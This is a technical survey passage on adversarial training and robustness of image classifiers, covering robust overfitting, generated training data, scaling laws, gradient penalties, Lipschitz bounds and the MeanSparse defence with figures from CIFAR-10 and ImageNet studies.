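Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse at labelling test images when they train for longer, so developers often train for as long as they can afford. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this habit is harmful in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test images. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training it was down to 48.6%, although the loss on perturbed training images had kept falling. They named this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

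| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The best figures are slightly flattering, because Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch by looking at the test set.

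Robust overfitting does not involve gradient masking, unlike the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, and PGD remains a good attack throughout training. The decision boundary stays outside the boxes of allowed perturbations around the training images, but it crosses more of the boxes around test images as training continues.

The choice of epoch also explains most of the lead that TRADES had over the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Plain PGD training reaches 56.8% robust accuracy if it stops at its best epoch, about the same as the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES overfits too, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end.

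Rice and colleagues tried many ways to prevent the decline. Smoother learning-rate schedules only smoothed the curve, and their best epochs were worse than with a sudden drop. Larger networks overfitted as well. Penalties on large weights, cutout (which masks part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images) helped to varying degrees, but none beat stopping early. The one partial exception was adding unlabelled images, which gave better results at some epochs but made test performance swing widely. The same decline appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, where the 2025 learning curves of a ResNet-18 peak right after the first drop in the learning rate.

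### Why robust learning needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation based on an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Class +1 is centred at θ, a list of d numbers, and class −1 is centred at −θ. Each example x is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to estimate θ, and uses this average as the weights of a linear classifier.

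Suppose that d is 3,072, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4. A single coordinate is a poor guide to the class because the noise is four times the size of the signal, but a classifier that combines all 3,072 coordinates labels about 99.9% of new examples correctly, even when built from just one training example. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to 0.5, which is half the distance from a class centre to zero, the same classifier fails on about 98% of examples. Most of each weight is noise from the one training example, and the attacker can exploit that noise as easily as the signal. Averaging 16 training examples reduces the noise to a quarter, and the classifier then withstands the attack on more than 99.9% of new examples.

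Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version in which σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), so that one example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. For budgets ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm has an expected robust accuracy noticeably above 50%, which a classifier can achieve by giving every input the same label. At a fixed budget, the data needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the data needed for clean accuracy does not grow.

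On some kinds of data, a classifier can become robust without extra training examples. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no more than for clean accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network gave it nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, but the protection does not depend on this, because a change of 0.1 cannot push a black pixel past the halfway point.

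CIFAR-10 photographs have no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide network against PGD that fit the perturbed training images almost completely, but it correctly classified only 47% of perturbed test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones. On SVHN, as the training set grew, robust accuracy kept improving well after clean accuracy had levelled off.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data robustness and accuracy conflict however many examples are available, while Schmidt and colleagues described data for which more examples would make a classifier robust. Real photographs may not resemble either kind of data, so finding out which problem matters more on CIFAR-10 requires adding images and measuring the effect.

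### Remedies that need no new images

**Early stopping** is the remedy that takes the least compute, but the epoch must be chosen without using the test set. Wang and colleagues set aside the first 1,024 training images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), whose training recipe most later work follows. According to Wu and colleagues, Wang's team attacked these images with 40-step PGD after every epoch and kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy.

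**Weight averaging** keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, which follows the trained weights θ slowly:

θ̄ ← τ·θ̄ + (1 − τ)·θ

With the usual τ = 0.995, the copy is roughly an average over the last 200 updates. Training continues from θ, but the developer tests and deploys θ̄. Averaging cancels some of the noise that individual batches add to the weights. RobustBench lists one WideResNet variant with and without averaging, which raised robust accuracy from 61.6% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%.

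**Adversarial weight perturbation**, introduced in a 2020 paper called *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, applies the min-max idea to the weights as well as the image:

min_θ max_v E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

Here v is a small change to the weights, limited in proportion to their size. After finding the perturbed images, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, on the theory that such weights depend less on the particular training images. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way has 56.2% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 53.1% for the TRADES network of the same architecture. Among WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with extra photographs, the method's advantage over the best-known earlier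 network is only half a point (60.0% against 59.5%), and clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. The comparison is rough because these networks come from different papers, but it fits the idea that the method partly makes up for a lack of data.

### Unlabelled photographs and generated images

The earlier of those two WideResNet-28-10 networks comes from Carmon and colleagues (2019), who added half a million unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used self-training, in which an ordinary classifier predicts the missing labels. The Gaussian example suggests why predicted labels are good enough. One labelled example was sufficient to train a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time when there is no attack, and that classifier can label the other 15 examples that the robust one needs. Carmon and colleagues' network reached 59.5% robust accuracy,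 compared with 53.4% for a larger network that Rice and colleagues trained without extra images.

Suitable photographs are not always available, and Wang and colleagues showed that a diffusion model can replace them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then create new ones by starting from pure noise. Theirs had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images. It generates an image for a requested class, so every image comes with a label. The recipe for a WideResNet is as follows:

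1. Generate between one million and 50 million labelled images.
2. Fill each batch with 80% generated and 20% real images.
3. Train with TRADES at β = 5, using ten attack steps of 2/255 and label smoothing of 0.1, which makes the target for the correct class slightly less than certain.
4. Average the weights with τ = 0.995, and choose the epoch on the held-out images.

Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate for this recipe. They settled on batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images. For larger sets they used batches of 2,048 and a rate of 0.2, or 0.1 with 300 million images.

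An epoch in this literature means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, whether the images are real or generated. A run of 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images therefore uses each generated image about five times and each real one nearly 500 times.

Increasing the share of generated images in the training data raises robust accuracy considerably at first, but has little effect beyond about 80%. Wu and colleagues tested different shares on ViT-B/2, a vision transformer with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. With real images alone, the network reached 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.2% clean accuracy. With 10% generated images, these rose to 62.6% and 88.9%. Robust accuracy was 73.5% with 80% generated images, peaked at 73.8% with 90%, and was 73.6% with no real images. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven generated images for every real one, and also trained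 a network on generated images alone that reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The table shows how much generated images have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first four rows come from a comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), and the last two from Bartoldson and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the width relative to a standard network.

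| Architecture | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

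The architecture and the length of training change along with the data, so the additional images do not explain all of the improvement. They clearly explain most of it in the first step, where robust accuracy rose by 8 points and clean accuracy by 6.5 points even though the network was shallower. Between the second and third rows, the architecture stays the same but training is six times longer. Doubling the epochs with one million images added only 0.6 points, which suggests that the additional images account for much of the 4-point gain.

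At the top of the table, training time matters more. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% robust accuracy, less than a point above the much smaller ViT-B/2 trained on the same images for the same number of epochs. Another 8,000 epochs raised it to 74.97% (74.94% in one of the paper's tables). At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the full run takes about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

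That result appears to be the record, although the RobustBench ranking of April 2026 does not include it. That ranking lists the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues first, as does *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). MeanSparse, an add-on to that WideResNet, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack that took the add-on into account.

Clean and robust accuracy rose together in every row, so a shortage of data explains much of the trade-off between them on CIFAR-10, which had looked unavoidable. It is less clear why images from a generator trained only on the original 50,000 images help so much. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic images give better results. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the main factor, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

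### Using the diffusion model's features

Huang and colleagues guide adversarial training with a diffusion model's internal features, a method they call diffusion representation alignment. The model has to compute these features to remove noise, and they represent what an image contains. Generating images with a diffusion model uses only its output, not these features.

For each training image, they add a little noise to the clean version, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and record the activations near the middle of the network. The classifier processes the adversarial version of the same image, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space. The training loss becomes

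L_total = L_AT − λ · cos( g(h_adv), h_diff )

where L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, g is the projection head, h_adv and h_diff are the two sets of features, and cos is their cosine similarity. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2. The second term rewards the classifier for computing much the same features from an attacked image as the diffusion model computes from the clean one.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
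|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

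The perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255. For the WideResNets on CIFAR-10, alignment raises robust accuracy by 2.44 points without generated images, 0.74 points with one million and 0.55 points with 20 million, so the features and the generated images seem to provide some of the same information. With one million generated images, alignment improves robust accuracy about as much as doubling the number of training epochs.

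Huang and colleagues also tested whether aligning the classifier with any network trained on noisy images would improve robustness. They trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, then aligned the classifier with it. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% without any alignment, so alignment seems to help only if the encoder has learned to generate images.

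The developer discards the diffusion model and the projection head after training, so an attacker faces an ordinary network with no random steps. AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable test of this defence, but it would not be for one that ran the diffusion model on every input.

### A scaling law for robustness

Since more images, larger networks and longer training all help, it is natural to ask how far they can go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of WideResNet and dataset and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

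L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training images. The term E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. The quality of the images enters through the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones and is zero when they match. The fitted values are

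A = 6.69, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, B′ = 9.89·(1 + FID)^(−0.28), E′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16

A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

The largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Their best generator has an FID of 1.65. These values give a loss of 0.695, of which 0.059 comes from the network's size, 0.075 from the limited number of images, and 0.561 from the floor E′. That loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.7%, and the measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%.

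Most of the loss comes from the floor, E′, so even an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images of this quality would reach only about 84% robust accuracy. With perfect images, E′ is 0.48 and the limit rises to 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. They estimate that approaching this limit, and with it human performance, would take about 10^30 floating-point operations even with unlimited perfect images. That would occupy 25,000 top-end AI chips of 2024 for roughly 3,000 years, and is several hundred million times the compute used to train their largest network.

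The formula is more practical as a guide to balancing N and D at ordinary compute budgets. Training takes about 7,822·N·D operations, and the loss for a given amount of compute is lowest when N and D grow at about the same rate. By this standard, earlier record networks were too large for the number of images they trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images, using the same compute that Wang and colleagues had used for one of 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger one, and takes less compute to run.

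The estimate of 10^30 is less reliable than the advice on network size because it extends a curve almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, and the constants describe WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with one training recipe. For a WideResNet the size of ViT-L/2, with the same number of training images and the same generator FID of 1.82, the formula predicts about 73%, two points below ViT-L/2's measured result. A better architecture can evidently shift the curve, but nobody has measured whether it also shifts the plateau.

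### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images had actually changed class. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people later labelled the clean versions. On average, the people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on this figure.

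A stricter count found fewer invalid images, 727 in total, or 7.3% of the test set. It treated an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest were too unclear to identify. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

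The 90.5% figure is weakly supported because it comes from three labellers on the team that ran the study, and its closeness to the plateau of 89.8% could be a coincidence. The labellers also had an easier task than the network, because the attack was not aimed at them. But the study shows that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a 32 × 32 image depicts, at least when the attacker computes it on a very robust network. To score 100% on this test, a network would have to give such images their original labels, which no longer match what they depict.

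The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks partly like a dog after ten PGD steps, and adversarial training would teach the network to classify it as a horse. They suggest removing such images from both training and testing, but do not measure whether removing them from training helps.

### Other norms and budgets

Huang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks that were all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and also attacked them under the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 0.5. ViT-B/2 with 50 million generated images had 72.0% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same number of images against ℓ2 perturbations, and it reached 85.4%. Training against one norm thus gives considerable protection against the other, since an undefended network would have almost none, but it leaves a gap of 13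 points.

Progress under the training norm also fails to carry over reliably. These networks all trained at ℓ∞ budgets, of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Network | Generated images | ℓ∞, training budget | ℓ2 (0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
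| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 50.75% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 with alignment | 4 million | 55.53% | 55.81% |

The larger WideResNet is 3.4 points better under ℓ∞ and slightly worse under ℓ2. On ImageNet, adding generated images raised ℓ∞ robustness by 3.3 points but lowered ℓ2 robustness by 2.5. Aligning the features more than made up for the drop in ℓ2 robustness, which is a stronger argument for using the method on this network than its 0.65-point gain under ℓ∞.

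Robustness does carry over to a smaller budget under the same norm. The WideResNet-28-10 in the first row has 88.4% robust accuracy at 2/255, only four points below its clean accuracy.

Real attackers can also rotate, distort or recolour an image, and norms describe these changes poorly. In 2023, Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench to measure robustness to many kinds of attack at once. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), they tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Newer defences were more robust on average than older ones, but in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. The worst-case result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks are, since any classifier fails if the image changes enough. Even so, average robustness is a poor guide to safety when the attacker chooses the attack. Talluri also tested leading CIFAR-10 models across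 several norms and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

Size alone seems to help a network resist changes that nobody has optimised against it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports error rates averaged over random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. The average fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of how the model was trained. Despite the paper's title, these results are little evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation. For example, RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

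### Whether robust networks see categories as people do

If adversarial training taught a network what people look for in an image, its robustness might extend to changes left out of training. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust ImageNet classifiers. For pairs of these classifiers, they searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that the two confidently assigned to different classes. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each image.

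On images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers, but the four scores could have differed from one another and barely did. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, so people were not guessing. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a classifier that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about as high, even on images designed against it.

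A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to create the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often.

These images lie far outside the small boxes around photographs that adversarial training covers, so the results do not contradict the classifiers' measured robustness. Within the boxes, training has moved the boundary to where people would put it, except on images that the attack itself has spoiled. But the training objective does not determine where the boundary goes outside them, and classifiers with higher RobustBench scores do not place it any closer to where people would.

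## Making the classifier less sensitive to its input

Some defences directly reduce a classifier's sensitivity to its input, usually by penalising its gradients. They tend to need less compute than adversarial training, which reduces sensitivity only indirectly. However, their results are easier to misread, because robust networks and networks with masked gradients can both have small gradients.

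### The first-order bound

Let g be the input gradient ∇ₓL at an image x. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about Σgᵢδᵢ, which has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation is therefore the FGSM step, ε·sign(g):

max_{δ∈S} L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ε·Σ|gᵢ| = ε·‖g‖₁

The sum ‖g‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If it is 20 and ε is 8/255, the loss can rise by about 0.63. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. A rise of 0.63 reduces p from 95% to about 51%, so the label stays correct. If p starts at 90%, it drops to 48%, and another class may win.

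In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived this bound for other norms too. Under an ℓ2 budget, for example, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces its ℓ1 norm. They also refined the argument that larger images make classifiers more vulnerable. Networks usually start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, whereas the calculation for linear scores kept the weights the same size at every resolution. With these smaller starting weights, the worst-case shift for common architectures grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values.

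Measured gradients are broadly consistent with the bound. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares the input gradients of two versions of Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. The gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged 3,892 for the ordinary network and 37 for the adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, it averaged 11 on images that withstood a 10-step PGD attack and 76 on those that did not.

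### Turning the bound into a penalty

If a large input gradient makes a network vulnerable, training can penalise it. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced such a penalty in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, long before the term "adversarial example" existed, to improve accuracy on new characters. Their method, double backpropagation, backpropagates once to compute the input gradient and again to compute how the weights affect its size.

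Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence, using the objective

L(x) + λ·‖g‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their small networks, trained on digits and letters, resisted FGSM examples made on other models but remained vulnerable to white-box attacks. The accuracy figures come from single-step attacks on simple datasets, so they are weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

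The penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images is, to first order, the same as adding (ε/2)·‖g‖₁ to the clean loss. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, so a network with a small penalty at the end of training can still be sensitive to changes in new images.

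Double backpropagation is slow on large networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids it by estimating the gradient's size from the change in the loss over a short step. For the ℓ1 norm, such an estimate is

‖g‖₁ ≈ [ L(x + h·sign(g)) − L(x) ] / h

where h is the step size. With finite differences of this kind, robust ImageNet training took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

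### Where the straight line fails

The gradient describes the loss at one point, and the loss may curve upwards before the edge of the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, added a quadratic term to the approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½·δᵀHδ

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Let ν be its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label. If the quadratic approximation holds, any successful perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at least

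(‖g‖₂/ν)·( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1 )

Suppose that c = 1 and ‖g‖₂ = 1. This minimum length is 1 with no curvature, but only 0.33 with ν = 12. Cutting the gradient to a tenth of its size would increase the minimum length from 1 to 10 with no curvature, but only from 0.33 to 0.40 with ν = 12. A penalty that shrinks the gradient without reducing the curvature can therefore add very little to the minimum length.

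Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, and tested whether reducing it directly would also make a network robust. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty on the change in the gradient over a short step:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The step has to be finite because a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, is piecewise linear, so the curvature of its scores is zero almost everywhere, even when the gradient changes sharply from one piece to the next.

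After 20 epochs of CURE, an ordinary WideResNet had 41.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The CURE network's accuracy fell only to 41.1% under 100-step PGD, and was 44.5% under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely. The results also qualify the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear loss is harmless if its slope is small enough, and a small slope at the input can be misleading if the loss steepens nearby.

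### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the quadratic approximation with a direct measure of the error in the linear one:

γ = max_{δ∈S} | L(x + δ) − L(x) − gᵀδ |

The loss can then rise by at most ε·‖g‖₁ + γ under an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Unlike the first-order formula, this bound is exact if γ is the true maximum. In practice, a gradient-based search estimates γ and may miss the worst perturbation.

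On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Robust accuracy was 0.0% with one or two steps and 45.9% with four. Qin and colleagues therefore penalised γ itself, together with the change that the gradient predicts at the same perturbation:

L(x) + λ·γ + μ·|gᵀδ*|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is furthest off, and λ and μ are weights. Finding δ* took only two gradient steps on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, a 152-layer ResNet reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, in both cases on 128 TPU cores.

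The ImageNet comparison used 1,000 images and an untargeted attack, which only tries to cause an error of any kind. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues also ran a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Under this attack, robust accuracy fell from 55.3% to 49.8% for an adversarially trained network, but only from 55.0% to 52.8% for the locally linear one. A published CURE network had 37.6% robust accuracy under the same attack. The advantage of local linearity disappears at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on ImageNet, the locally linear network had 6.1% robust accuracy, compared with 6.3% for the adversarially trained one, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

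### A gradient penalty on modern networks

For years, the plain gradient penalty seemed too weak for ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made it competitive with the objective

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖g‖₁

where σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of pixel values before they enter the network. They trained Swin-B on clean images only, starting from an ordinary pretrained network, and compared it with three-step PGD training. The robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack.

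| Training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy with 63% of the compute. Increasing its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

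Smooth activation functions explain much of the improvement over earlier attempts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in their activations. With the input-gradient penalty, the ReLU version reached 6.8% robust accuracy and 16.9% clean accuracy, while the version with GeLU, a similar function without the kink, reached 30.0% and 60.3%. Under adversarial training, the two had similar robust accuracy, 31.6% with ReLU and 32.6% with GeLU. Training with the penalty relies on how the input gradient changes with the weights, and in a ReLU network that change is not smooth. Training also required an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

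The evidence against gradient masking is fairly good. White-box PGD, which uses the network's own gradients, was more effective than PGD perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network, leaving 54% accuracy rather than 63.6%. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's iterative attacks changed the result by only 0.02 points.

The remaining gap between the penalty and adversarial training appears to come from curvature away from the training images. The two robust networks had similar gradients and curvature at the clean image, but a short distance along the attack direction, both measures rose faster in the network trained with the penalty. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty applied to perturbed images gave 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% from adversarial training alone. The penalty is therefore at best a small addition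 for a developer with enough compute for PGD training.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. The same researchers trained a network to align its class gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising gradient size, and it reached 35.0% robust accuracy.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A penalty acts on the training images, so it cannot guarantee anything about a new image, but an architectural limit can. A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if moving the input by any distance changes each score by at most K times that distance.

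Suppose the winning score is ahead of every other by a margin m. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can lower the winning score by at most Kε and raise another by at most Kε, so the label cannot change if

m > 2Kε

With K = 1 and ε = 0.5, a margin above 1 proves that the classifier is robust on that image to every attack within the budget. Masked gradients cannot affect this result because the proof does not rely on running an attack.

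A developer can limit K by limiting how much each layer increases the distance between two inputs. If one layer at most doubles that distance and the next at most triples it, together they increase it at most sixfold. A linear layer increases distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU never increases them. Dividing every weight matrix by its largest singular value therefore keeps K at or below 1 for a plain chain of these layers. Without this step, if each of 20 layers could increase distances by up to 1.5 times, both the combined bound and the required margin at ε = 0.5 would be about 3,300.

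Multiplying all the scores by ten does not make the classifier more robust, because it multiplies both the margin m and the Lipschitz constant K by ten. Training has to produce large margins while K stays fixed, and this restricts what the network can learn. The bound on K found by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can also be very pessimistic, since the direction one layer stretches most is often not the one the next layer stretches most.

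An ℓ2 guarantee is also weak against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a classifier with K = 1 needs a margin of 3.5. On ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, even a perturbation within 4/255 can have a length of 6.1, which requires a margin of 12.2.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse makes a finished network ignore small variations in its internal features. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) apply it to adversarially trained networks without training them again. They combine the activation functions with an operator that uses the mean μ and standard deviation s of a feature:

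- If the feature's value is within α·s of μ, the operator replaces it with μ.
- Otherwise, the operator leaves the value unchanged.

The operator is based on the idea that variations close to the mean contain little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them. It raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

Suppose μ = 1, s = 0.5 and α = 0.2, so the operator replaces every value from 0.9 to 1.1 with 1. A perturbation that moves the feature from 1.00 to 1.08 has no effect. But moving it from 1.08 to 1.12 makes the output jump from 1 to 1.12, three times the change in the input. The operator therefore removes some small changes and enlarges others, and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its gradient is zero inside this range and one outside it, so the gradient an attacker computes does not reflect the jump.

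Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. They tested it on a ResNet-18 with Square Attack and an adapted form of PGD. The lowest robust accuracy was 53.56% with MeanSparse and 51.56% without it. This suggests a real benefit on that network but does not establish one for the much larger networks that set the records. Defenders' own adaptive tests are also often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such tests.

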